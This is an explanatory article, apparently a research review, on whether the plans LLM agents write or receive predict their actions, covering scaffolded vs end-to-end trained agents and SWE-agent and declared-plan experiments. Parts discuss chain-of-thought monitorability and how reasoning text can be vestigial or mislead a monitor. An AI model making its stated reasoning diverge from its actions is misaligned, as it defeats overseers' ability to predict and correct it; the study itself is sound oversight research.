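# Whether stated plans will still predict behavior in agents trained end to end

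## Explicit plans, scaffolds and agents trained end to end

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model, runs the tool calls the model writes (a web search, a shell command, an edit to a file) and returns the results to the model until the task ends. Many agents also produce plans. An explicit plan is text, written before or during a task, that sets out the steps the agent will take. It may come from a person, the surrounding software or the model. People use these plans to predict what an agent will do. A programmer reads one before approving a change to a codebase, and a safety team checks one for signs of a harmful action early enough to stop it.

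Developers have changed how agents come to plan. In 2022 and 2023 the instruction to plan came from a scaffold, the program that supplies a model with prompts, tools and control flow. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, calls this program a harness and distinguishes it from the model, which only predicts the next token. By 2025 some developers were training models on whole tasks and letting them learn when and how to plan. An agent trained this way may still write plans, but it is an open question whether they will predict its actions better than a scaffolded agent's plans do, worse, or not at all.

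### One task, run two ways

Suppose a user wants to know which of ten city bike-share schemes closed between 2020 and 2025, and why.

A planning scaffold first prompts the model for a numbered plan. For example, the model might return four steps: list the schemes, search the news for each, check the dates against city records, and write the summary. The program stores the list and calls the model once per step, each time with that step and the notes so far. If the news search shows that a city sold a scheme to a private operator who renamed it, no step covers that case. Unless the programmer wrote a branch for revising the plan, the program continues through the list, and the summary may well include a closure that never happened.

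An agent trained end to end gets the question and a description of its tools. It reasons in text, sends a search, reads the results and chooses its next query based on them, so if it finds that the scheme has been renamed, it can search for the new name. It stops when it gives a final answer. Its reasoning may include a plan, but the program running the agent neither prompts for one nor parses it.

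Josh Tobin, who led OpenAI's deep research product with Isa Fulford, described both designs in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. At an earlier startup, he had built agents as graphs of operations that ran in a sequence defined by humans, with language models at some of the nodes. The prototypes were quick to build but broke in use, because nobody could anticipate every branch and nobody had trained the models to make the decisions the graph required. Fulford still recommended graphs for specific, predictable workflows, and Tobin would keep hard rules, such as never touching a certain database, in human-written code. Both were speaking three weeks after their own product launched, so their judgment of the rival design deserves some skepticism.

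### Planning scaffolds, 2022 to 2023

The basic loop of reasoning and acting came from prompting alone. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted a frozen model, PaLM-540B, with a few worked examples that mixed short written thoughts with actions. The thoughts split a goal into steps, tracked progress and revised the plan when something went wrong. The method expands the agent's set of actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action in *L* doesn't affect the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context for the model's later outputs, so a written plan can affect behavior only through that context. On ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, and WebShop, a shopping-site benchmark, this prompting achieved success rates 34 and 10 percentage points higher than imitation and reinforcement learning methods.

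Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* that GPT-3, when told simply to think step by step, left out a needed step in 12 of 100 sampled arithmetic problems. They instead told the model to "devise a plan to solve the problem" and then carry it out, which raised average accuracy on six arithmetic datasets from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer prompt, which also told the model to extract the variables and watch its calculations, reached 76.7%. The model had no tools or environment, and it wrote the plan and then carried it out in a single piece of text. Keeping plan and execution consistent is much easier in that setting than over a run of fifty tool calls.

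AutoGPT, an open-source program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, applied planning to open-ended tasks. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a developer on OpenAI's forum analyzed its main prompt and ran it by hand through GPT-4. Every reply had to fill in a fixed form with a "plan" field, a field for self-criticism and exactly one command. Asked for a short story about flowers, the model first wrote a seven-item plan, from researching the meanings of flowers to tweeting the finished story, and issued a web search as its command. Later replies repeated the list with the finished item removed. The program executed only the command. It included the plan in the next prompt as history, but no code checked the command against the plan. When the run reached the item about choosing the best story idea, the model often proposed writing a program to do the ranking,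 and at times it picked the command for doing nothing. This was one person's experiment over one night, so it only illustrates how little ensured that the command followed the plan.

Researchers disagreed early on about whether the planning text improved performance. Yao and colleagues found that their prompts, which included thoughts, consistently outperformed action-only prompts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed most of the gains to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and none to interleaving thoughts with actions or to the content of the thoughts.

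### Training on whole tasks

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an agent that browses the web for 5 to 30 minutes and returns a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company trained it with "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks", and through that training the model learned to plan a multi-step search, carry it out and backtrack. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), another model graded the responses during training, using known correct answers for some tasks and rubrics for more open-ended ones.

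Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, followed in June with *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), which specifies the agent's loop. At step *t* the model receives a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, which at the start holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's question. It writes a passage of thinking and one action, which either calls a tool or ends the run. Some scaffold remains, since a context manager discards documents the model no longer needs, but the company used no workflow templates, and one model learned planning, perception and tool use together. The agent averages 23 reasoning steps and visits more than 200 web addresses per task. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, and Moonshot credits almost all of the rise to this training. The approach has since spread beyond product teams. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale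 End-to-End RL* presents ASearcher, a search agent trained the same way with only basic search tools.

Developers usually train such agents with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards the result of an attempt and does not grade the steps or the reasoning. The model tries each task several times, with some randomness in what it writes. A grader scores the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the text of the successful attempts more probable. Over many rounds, habits that accompany success become more common. Moonshot used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm of this kind, modified to favor short attempts. In a correct attempt of *T* steps, step *i* receives *r* × γ<sup>*T*−*i*</sup>, where *r* is the reward for the outcome and γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.9, the first step of a 5-step success would receive 0.66*r*, and the first step of a 20-step success only 0.14*r*.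 Under this rule, a tool call that merely rewrites a task list reduces the reward because it adds a step, whereas a plan inside the thinking of an existing step does not. The algorithm also reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including useless text.

### Four kinds of plan text

The word "plan" covers texts of different origin, and evidence about one kind may not carry over to another.

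Some scaffolds give the model a plan in the prompt. SWE-agent, which is used to repair software, instructs the model to locate the faulty code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call such a plan advisory because nothing enforces it, and they expect its influence to shrink as error messages and file contents fill the context.

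A declared plan is one the model writes itself at the start, as in Plan-and-Solve. The scaffold may leave the model free to depart from it, or turn it into an enforced plan by dispatching the steps one by one. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiment on this contrast.

Running task lists are familiar from coding tools. In *What have we learned about building agentic AI tools?*, Goedecke advises developers to have the agent begin with an explicit plan and check items off as it goes, which in his experience keeps long runs coherent. Because the list changes during the run, it can match the agent's actions without having predicted them, for example when the model adds an item after doing the work.

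The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Plans appear in it piecemeal, often as remarks about what to check next. Ronacher (2026) points out in *What Is Reasoning* that it is ordinary text that the model has been trained to put in a separate channel before the final answer. Developers of closed models usually hide the chain of thought. In OpenAI's deep research, a second model summarizes it for users, so the plan they read is a paraphrase. The monitorability of a chain of thought is how well someone reading the original can tell what the model is doing or about to do.

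### Adherence, predictive value and causal role

Adherence is the extent to which an agent carries out a plan's steps, and in the stated order when order matters. Oota and colleagues measure the two parts separately, as plan adherence and plan-order faithfulness. Predictive value is how much better an observer forecasts the agent's actions with the plan than without it. A plan has a causal role if changing it changes the actions.

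An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Two coding agents each fix 100 bugs, and we look only at whether they write a test before changing the code. Agent A's plan always says "test first", and it writes the test first in 90 runs. Agent B's plan says "test first" in 50 runs and "no test first" in the other 50, and it follows each kind of plan in 40 of the 50 runs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
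|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent follows its plan | 90 | 80 |
| Observer right without reading the plan | 90 | 50 |
| Observer right after reading the plan | 90 | 80 |
| Gain from reading the plan | 0 | 30 |

An observer who always guesses that Agent A will test first is right 90 times without reading its plan, so the plan adds nothing to what the observer could predict from the agent's habits. Agent B tests first in half of its runs, 40 times as planned and 10 times against its plan, so an observer who can't see the plan can do no better than chance. Agent B's plan is therefore more useful for predicting behavior, even though Agent A follows its plan more often.

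*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) centers on a formal counterpart to predictive value, the conditional mutual information *I*(*Z*;*O*|*X*). This is how much the chain of thought *Z* reduces uncertainty about the output *O* for someone who already knows the prompt *X*. If *Z* is the plan and *O* is the choice to test first, Agent A's plan scores zero because it never varies. Reading Agent B's plan reduces the observer's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, a gain of about 0.28 bits per run. The paper also distinguishes an ideal reader from one of limited ability, who may extract less information than the text contains.

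These figures don't show whether the plans cause the actions. To find out, an experimenter has to edit the plans before the agent acts, for example by changing "test first" to "no test first" in the 50 runs where Agent B wrote it, and count how many runs still begin with a test. If 40 do, the plan had little effect, and something earlier, perhaps how hard the bug looked, produced both the sentence and the action. If only 10 do, the plan was influencing the action. The same edit could stop Agent A from testing at all, in which case its plan would have a causal role but no predictive value. Yao and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment when they showed that a person could redirect a ReAct agent by editing its thoughts.

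A text can also influence a model's behavior and still be inaccurate. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that swapping models' reasoning traces on grade-school math sharply reduced accuracy only when the problems were large, which suggests that the models needed the trace for those problems. But a trace that a model needs can still contain a wrong derivation, which will mislead a monitor who reads it.

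### Three forecasts

The closer-match forecast is that the plans of agents trained end to end will predict their actions better than the plans of scaffolded agents did. The argument for it, from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), is that models cannot complete some hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, so on those tasks the text must contain the reasoning they actually use.

The looser-match forecast is that agents will keep writing plans but depart from them more. Liu and colleagues found that agents without an explicit plan fall back on workflows they learned in training, and the more training strengthens those workflows, the more easily they will override the plan.

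The third possibility is that the plan is vestigial: it has no causal role, but training has left it in place. Outcome rewards reinforce all the text in a successful attempt, so planning sentences can survive without ever having helped.

High adherence is not enough to distinguish a closer match from a vestigial plan, because a vestigial plan may describe a fixed habit, as Agent A's might, and match the actions 90 times in 100. Distinguishing them requires measuring the plan's predictive value and intervening on its text. A looser match would directly lower adherence.

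All three forecasts assume that developers will not try to shape the text, but developers could. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes making monitorability an explicit target of training, because training shapes the chain of thought to earn reward, while a monitor uses it to predict the output. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the experimenters had deliberately degraded, and in undegraded models it improved the prediction of safety-relevant behavior on three benchmarks.

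## SWE-agent: do coding agents follow a plan they are given?

A plan is easiest to check when every agent receives it in the same words, as with the advisory plan in SWE-agent, a bug-fixing scaffold. In a large experiment, Liu and colleagues deleted, shortened, lengthened, reordered and repeated this plan, and recorded what the agents did each time. Because they changed the plan themselves, their results help show whether it affects what agents do, as well as how closely agents follow it. Agents followed the plan best where it matched the way they already worked. When it conflicted with a model's own routine, the model often kept to its routine.

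Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent with four models. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose model, and Devstral-small is Mistral AI's compact coding model. The tasks included 497 from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub, and the 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and overlaps less with the text models train on. The models solved so few of the Pro tasks that the comparison covers only the 31 that at least one model had solved under the standard plan.

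The study has 21,120 trajectories, which equals 528 tasks times four models times ten runs. Ten runs would fit three under the standard plan and one under each of the seven altered plans. A single run per task is weak evidence for small differences, as the repeat runs confirmed.

### The plan and the compliance score

The standard plan's four phases are navigation, reproduction (writing a test that fails because of the bug), patching and validation.

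To compare a run with the plan, Liu and colleagues wrote a program that labels every action. Searching or opening files counts as navigation, and editing the application's code counts as patching. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction if it happens before the first edit to the application and as validation if it happens after. Running the repository's existing tests counts as regression testing, which the standard plan doesn't include. Two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement).

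Each run then gets three marks between 0 and 1.

- **Coverage** is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once.
- **Order** is the share of the plan's phases that first occur in the planned sequence. The program lists the step at which each phase first occurs, finds the longest increasing subsequence, and divides its length by the number of phases in the plan.
- **Fidelity** is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan leaves out.

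The compliance score is the geometric mean of the three marks:

score = (coverage × order × fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>

A run that navigates, patches and submits covers two of the plan's four phases, so its coverage is 0.5. Those two phases are in the right order, but the order score is also divided by four, so it is 0.5 too. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The geometric mean of the three scores is 0.63. In another run, the agent began writing tests at step 1, navigating at step 5, patching at step 8 and validating at step 10. The plan puts navigating before writing tests, so in plan order these steps are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence (1, 8, 10) contains three of the four steps, so the order score is 0.75.

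| Run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four in order, plus the repository's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| All four, with reproduction before navigation | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Reproduction skipped | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Navigation and patching only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

Skipping a phase lowers an agent's marks for both coverage and order, so the score penalizes omissions more than detours. Almost any serious attempt scores at least 0.63, even if the model has never seen the plan, because an agent can hardly fix a bug without finding the file and editing it.

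*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instead uses a language model as the judge. The model reads the whole trace, finds the plan, and checks the steps one by one. If the agent replans, the judge checks later actions against the new plan. Liu and colleagues object that this method is expensive and potentially unstable. Their own rules give the same answer every time, but they only work for plans whose phases a program can recognize from commands, and they don't account for agents that change their plans for good reasons.

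Scoring rules also differ on extra work. Oota and colleagues, who study plans that models write themselves, instruct their judge to ignore extra actions unless they replace or block a planned step. Under that rule, running the repository's existing tests would not lower an agent's fidelity, as it does here.

### What happened when the plan changed

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small consistently went through the four phases in order, but it also did a lot of work outside them. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction, though it wrote a test first more often when the bug was hard. DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost entirely within the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it often skipped phases or did them in a different order. DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest of the four models on coverage and order.

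Compliance scores were higher on runs that fixed the bug. That doesn't show that compliance fixes bugs, because a run that breaks off early will both fail and score low. The edits to the plan are better evidence. The table shows how each edit changed the number of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the standard plan. It leaves out DeepSeek-R1 because a technical fault distorted its results.

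| Change to the plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan deleted | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | Substantially lower |
| Reproduction removed | Notably lower | Notably lower | Lower |
| Validation removed | Much lower | Lower, but less so than without reproduction | Slightly lower |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Barely lower | Barely lower | Lower |
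| Summary of changes added at the end | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| Reproduction moved after the patch | Moderately lower | Moderately lower | 191 fixed before, 196 after |
| Plan repeated every five steps | Higher | Higher | Higher |

DeepSeek-V3 fixed five more bugs with the reordered plan than with the standard one, but the gain is probably noise. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, DeepSeek-V3 had the same outcome all three times on only 323 of the 497 tasks. On the other 174, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed with the same instructions. Outcomes were consistent on 401 tasks for GPT-5 mini, 308 for Devstral-small and 287 for DeepSeek-R1. After correcting for this variation, Liu and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's success rate at 38.3% with the standard plan and 38% with the reordered one.

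They also conclude that a bad plan hurts more than no plan. The evidence is good for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, whose performance fell only a little without a plan and more with a plan that left out reproduction. It is weaker for DeepSeek-V3, whose performance fell a lot without a plan and only a little with a plan that left out validation, a phase it tended to skip anyway.

The reminders gave the most consistent gains, with all four models fixing more bugs. Every five steps, the scaffold reinserted the standard plan into the context, a technique that Anthropic has also tried in its coding tool Claude Code. Liu and colleagues think a reminder offsets the crowding of the context and stops the agent from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories.

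That explanation fits the success rates better than the compliance scores. Only DeepSeek-V3's compliance improved, and its runs were short, averaging 15 distinct actions against 86 for Devstral-small. If agents departed from the plan mainly because their context grew longer, reminders should have helped most in the long runs. However, Devstral-small was already following the phases closely, which left little room for improvement.

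### Is it the plan or the habit?

Deleting the plan is the most direct way to find out what the agents would have done without it. The prompt then only told the model to change the code to meet the requirements in the bug report. Devstral-small still began by navigating, and most of its runs still went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation, with other work in between. GPT-5 mini kept the same sequence but often skipped reproduction, as it usually did with the plan. The two DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched.

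The compliance score can give a rough idea of how much the plan contributed. DeepSeek-V3's habitual run, navigating and patching, would score 0.63 against the standard plan. With a plan that also included a summary step, the model scored 0.81 on the bugs it fixed and 0.78 on the rest, and it scored nearly the same under the standard plan. The plan may therefore account for roughly 0.15 to 0.2 of DeepSeek-V3's score. Devstral-small scored about 0.9 with the plan, but a run that follows its own routine and also runs the existing tests would score 0.93, so the plan added nothing that this measure can detect. The plan therefore has less influence on Devstral-small's behavior, even though its compliance score is higher.

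The reordered plan shows whether an agent is following instructions or habit, because the two call for different actions. Liu and colleagues instructed the agents to patch the code right after navigating, then write the reproduction test. Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Its next action was therefore predictable from its behavior without a plan, but not from the plan itself.

DeepSeek-V3 often did go straight from navigating to patching, but it does the same without a plan, so its compliance shows little about whether it can reorder its work when told to. Liu and colleagues interpret these results as agents choosing workflows that suit them over a poor instruction. Reproducing a bug before fixing it is good practice, but the experiment can't show whether the agents judged the instruction to be poor or followed a routine that training had made automatic.

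Other results show that the plan's text did change what the agents did. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small kept writing reproduction tests when they had no plan, but wrote them less consistently when given a plan that left out reproduction. When Liu and colleagues put the repository's existing tests at the start of the plan, GPT-5 mini ran them as its first step, while Devstral-small ran them only after navigating the repository.

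The plan sometimes caused agents to fail. With no plan, each model fixed some bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of this was chance, and the figures fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7 when Liu and colleagues counted only bugs that the model had failed to fix in all three runs with the standard plan. They read those cases and found the same pattern in each model. With the plan, the model wrote a faulty reproduction test and then patched and retested against it without success, whereas without the plan it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They suspect that in some cases the model had seen the fix during training, but even then the plan changed what it did.

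A plan can also help an agent that follows it badly. The DeepSeek models complied less than the others, yet removing the plan hurt them the most. Without it, their runs were shorter and they settled on a patch too early. The plan seems to have kept them working, even when they didn't carry out its steps.

The habits may come partly from the benchmark itself. If a model's training data included successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the model could reproduce the standard workflow from memory and appear to follow the plan. On the 31 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which are less likely to have leaked into training, compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models spent most of their effort navigating and patching repeatedly, and often never reached validation. Memorization would explain this, but so would difficulty, since an agent that can't find a working patch has less to validate. The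 true drop is probably larger, because Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that some model had solved under the standard plan, and compliance tends to be higher on solved tasks.

### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

Two of the four models allow a rough comparison of how reinforcement learning affects adherence to a plan. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same pretrained base, then fine-tuned V3 as a general assistant and gave R1 a large amount of reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a program can check. R1 followed the standard plan less closely than V3 did, in both coverage and order. Taken at face value, this supports the forecast that stated plans will match behavior less closely in agents trained end to end.

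R1's results are poor evidence of whether agents follow plans, because R1 often failed to operate the scaffold at all. When the plan left out the reproduction step, R1 wrote its tool calls as plain text in 349 instances, about 70% of the tasks. The scaffold couldn't run them and ended the attempt after repeated errors. When Liu and colleagues added a summary step at the end, the number rose to 413. A final summary has no obvious connection to how a model formats its tool calls, so the failures probably have little to do with R1's willingness to follow a plan.

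These failures lower the compliance score even if the model would have followed the rest of the plan. A run that breaks off after navigating gets 0.25 for both coverage and order under the standard plan, which gives it a compliance score of 0.40. The runs that fixed the bug are therefore the fairer comparison, since their tool calls must have worked well enough to produce a patch.

| Plan | V3, bug fixed | R1, bug fixed | V3, not fixed | R1, not fixed |
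|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction removed | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Existing tests added | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Validation removed | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Summary added | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

R1 and V3 score about the same on the bugs they fixed when reproduction is removed or existing tests are added. In the other two settings, R1 still scores lower, by 0.10 and 0.13. R1's average is much worse on the bugs it didn't fix, where broken tool calls would show up. Comparing only fixed bugs could mislead, because R1 fixed fewer of them and they may have been the easier ones. At most, R1 may be somewhat less compliant than V3 when its tool calls work.

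Even a clean difference between V3 and R1 would be weak evidence about agents trained end to end, because R1 was not trained as an agent. It was trained to solve problems by writing a long chain of thought and then an answer, with no environment to act in and no tool calls to learn from. Liu and colleagues speculate that R1's failures come from optimization for short-term reward, a known problem in reinforcement learning, but a simpler explanation is that it had little practice with tools. V3 and R1 were also trained separately from the same base model, so V3 could be better at following instructions because of its own fine-tuning rather than R1's reinforcement learning.

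### Before and after reinforcement learning

A clean experiment would measure how well one model follows plans before and after reinforcement learning on agent tasks. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. Developers that train agents keep intermediate versions of their models, so they could run this experiment, but outsiders rarely have versions of the same model from before and after this training.

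Liu and colleagues' method would suit a test of whether training changes how a model follows plans. The model would run before and after training with no plan, with the standard plan, and with the reordered plan, which puts patching first. The standard plan alone would not be enough, because training on bug fixing will probably strengthen the routine of navigating, reproducing, patching and validating, which would raise the compliance score even if the model had stopped using the plan. Under the reordered plan, the model would patch first more often if training had made it more responsive to plans, and reproduce the bug first more often if training had only strengthened its habits. Its tool calls would have to work equally well before and after training, or the result would have the same flaw as the comparison with R1.

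The nearest published work is *PilotRL* (2025), which trains an agent in which a planner writes a global plan and an executor acts on it step by step. In the first of three training stages, the executor is rewarded for correct format, success on the task, and output that matches the current plan step in meaning. The success reward also favors efficiency, giving 2 for reaching the goal directly and 0 for failing.

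*PilotRL* therefore addresses a different question, because it rewards the executor for matching the plan, which gives it a direct incentive to comply. Under outcome-based reinforcement learning, an agent has no reason to follow a plan unless doing so helps it succeed, so it is unclear whether it will keep following one. *PilotRL* treats the ability to follow the planner's guidance as the foundation of its method and trains it first, which suggests that its designers did not expect this ability to emerge from task rewards alone.

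Liu and colleagues similarly recommend that developers train models to follow whatever plan they receive, instead of training a particular workflow into them. Devstral-small shows why that matters for prediction. Its routine made it the most compliant of the four agents under the standard plan, but also made it ignore the order of a plan it had not learned.

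## Declared plans with and without a program that enforces them

SWE-agent gives every model a plan that someone else wrote, and Devstral-small kept to its own routine when the order of that plan changed. In an experiment by Oota and colleagues, models wrote their own plans but still often departed from them. Without a program enforcing the plan, they carried out every step in the stated order in 12% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks, and in 42% to 68% on a fourth. When a program handed out the steps one by one, the order was guaranteed, but agents left many steps unfinished.

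### The experiment

Oota and colleagues tested three models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, in three conditions. In the first, the model wrote no plan and picked one action at a time, as a ReAct agent does. In the second, it wrote a plan that stayed in its context while it acted in the same loop, and nothing compared its actions with the plan. In the third, a program controlled the run and gave the model one part of the plan at a time.

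The model also chose what kind of plan to make. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. In a sequential plan, the agent can rewrite the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan splits the task into subgoals and the subgoals into smaller steps. A search plan lists several alternative routes. The agent tries each one from a fresh start, and then a judge model picks the best attempt. In the third condition, each kind of plan had its own program.

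The tasks came from ALFWorld (134 household tasks), Mind2Web (1,341 tasks on websites), WebArena (204 tasks on sites such as shops and forums) and SWE-bench Verified (500 bug reports). Agents could take at most 24 steps in the environment, which is tight for software repair, where Devstral-small had averaged 86 distinct actions under SWE-agent. The agents also couldn't run tests when working on the bug reports.

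### How the check decides

A program with fixed rules decides whether an agent followed its plan. It drops any plan step that isn't an action, such as an explanatory remark, and matches each remaining step to an action in the run by purpose and target. A run passes only if every remaining step has a match and the matches come in the planned order. Extra actions in between are allowed.

In one example, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean it, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. It went to one countertop, then to a second where it found the mug, and did the rest as planned. The seven actions contain all six steps in order, so the extra trip doesn't matter.

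Another agent had to heat a tomato and throw it away. It found the tomato, took it to the microwave, and spent the rest of its 20 recorded actions there, mostly opening, closing and using the microwave. It never reached the garbage can, so some of its planned steps have no matching action. The agent got stuck on its plan rather than abandoning it, but the check fails agents in both cases. The check also gives no credit for completing five steps out of six.

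People also find this judgment hard. Two annotators independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 means chance agreement. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55 runs. The program agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Oota and colleagues take this as support for the program, but it also means that the pass rates depend on how one judges borderline cases. The near-perfect agreement in the SWE-agent study was on a much easier task, sorting single actions into types.

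### How often agents followed their own plans

The table shows the percentage of runs that passed the check when nothing enforced the plan, first for all plans and then by number of steps.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| | Gemma-4 | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
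| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| | Gemma-4 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| | Gemma-4 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| | Gemma-4 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

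These figures come from the paper's table of results, and the text contradicts it in places. The text gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but the table lists 12.1% for Gemma-4 on SWE-bench Verified. For WebArena, the text gives pass rates of about 66% to 69% and attributes them to short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps. In the table, WebArena plans average 5.1 to 6.7 steps, at least as long as those on Mind2Web, so plan length can't explain why agents followed their plans more often on WebArena.

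DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the ALFWorld tasks in this condition, but only 27% of runs passed the check. Unless the check excluded many runs as impossible to score, at least a fifth of all runs succeeded without following the plan to the end in the stated order. The plan may still have helped agents that failed the check.

### Are longer plans followed less closely?

Oota and colleagues conclude that agents deviate more as plans get longer. Pass rates do fall with length, but they would fall even if an agent were equally reliable at every step. An agent that carries out each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, completes a plan of *n* steps with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At *p* = 0.8, that is 41% for four steps and 17% for eight.

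Reversing the formula gives the implied rate per step for each pass rate. DeepSeek-V4 passed on 36.7% of ALFWorld plans with 4–5 steps. With a typical length of 4.5 steps, the rate per step is 0.367<sup>1/4.5</sup>, or 0.80. For plans with 6–7 steps, it is 0.214<sup>1/6.5</sup>, or 0.79. DeepSeek-V4 was about as reliable per step on the longer plans as on the shorter ones. The next table repeats this arithmetic, which is not in the paper, for every model and benchmark. Each cell gives the rate for 4–5 steps, then for 6–7.

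| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.86, 0.63 |
| Mind2Web | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.74, 0.75 | 0.72, 0.74 | 0.64, 0.61 |
| WebArena | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.91 |

In ten of the twelve cases, the per-step rate changes by less than 0.03, so compounding alone can account for nearly all of the drop. Only Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4 on ALFWorld become clearly less reliable per step.

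Those two exceptions may reflect the kind of plan as much as its length. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 nearly always declared a sequential plan, whereas Gemma-4 declared hierarchical plans slightly more often than sequential ones. Gemma-4's sequential plans averaged 4.3 steps and passed 49.4% of the time, while its hierarchical plans averaged 10 steps and passed 0.8% of the time. The longer plans were mostly hierarchical, and the step limit left less room to finish them, so these data can't separate the effects of plan type, plan length and the step limit.

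The rate per step is more informative than the pass rate for predicting an agent's behavior from its plan. At 0.8 per step, an agent follows all of a six-step plan about one time in four, but it follows the next two steps 64% of the time. A monitor who rereads the plan during the run and predicts only the next step or two will be right far more often than one who reads it once and trusts all of it.

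Even the rate per step measures adherence rather than predictive value, because an observer could guess many of the steps from the task alone. To measure what the plan adds to that guess, one would have to run the same check on agents that had no plan, comparing their steps with plans that other runs wrote for the same tasks. Oota and colleagues checked only runs in which the agent had a plan.

### What the plan does for success

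The table compares the percentage of tasks completed in the three conditions. In the last column, the program enforced the kind of plan the model had chosen.

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan left in context | Plan enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 66.7 |
| | Gemma-4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 56.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
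| | Qwen3.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| | Gemma-4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 31.3 |
| | Gemma-4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 25.7 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 40.4 |
| | Gemma-4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 43.2 |

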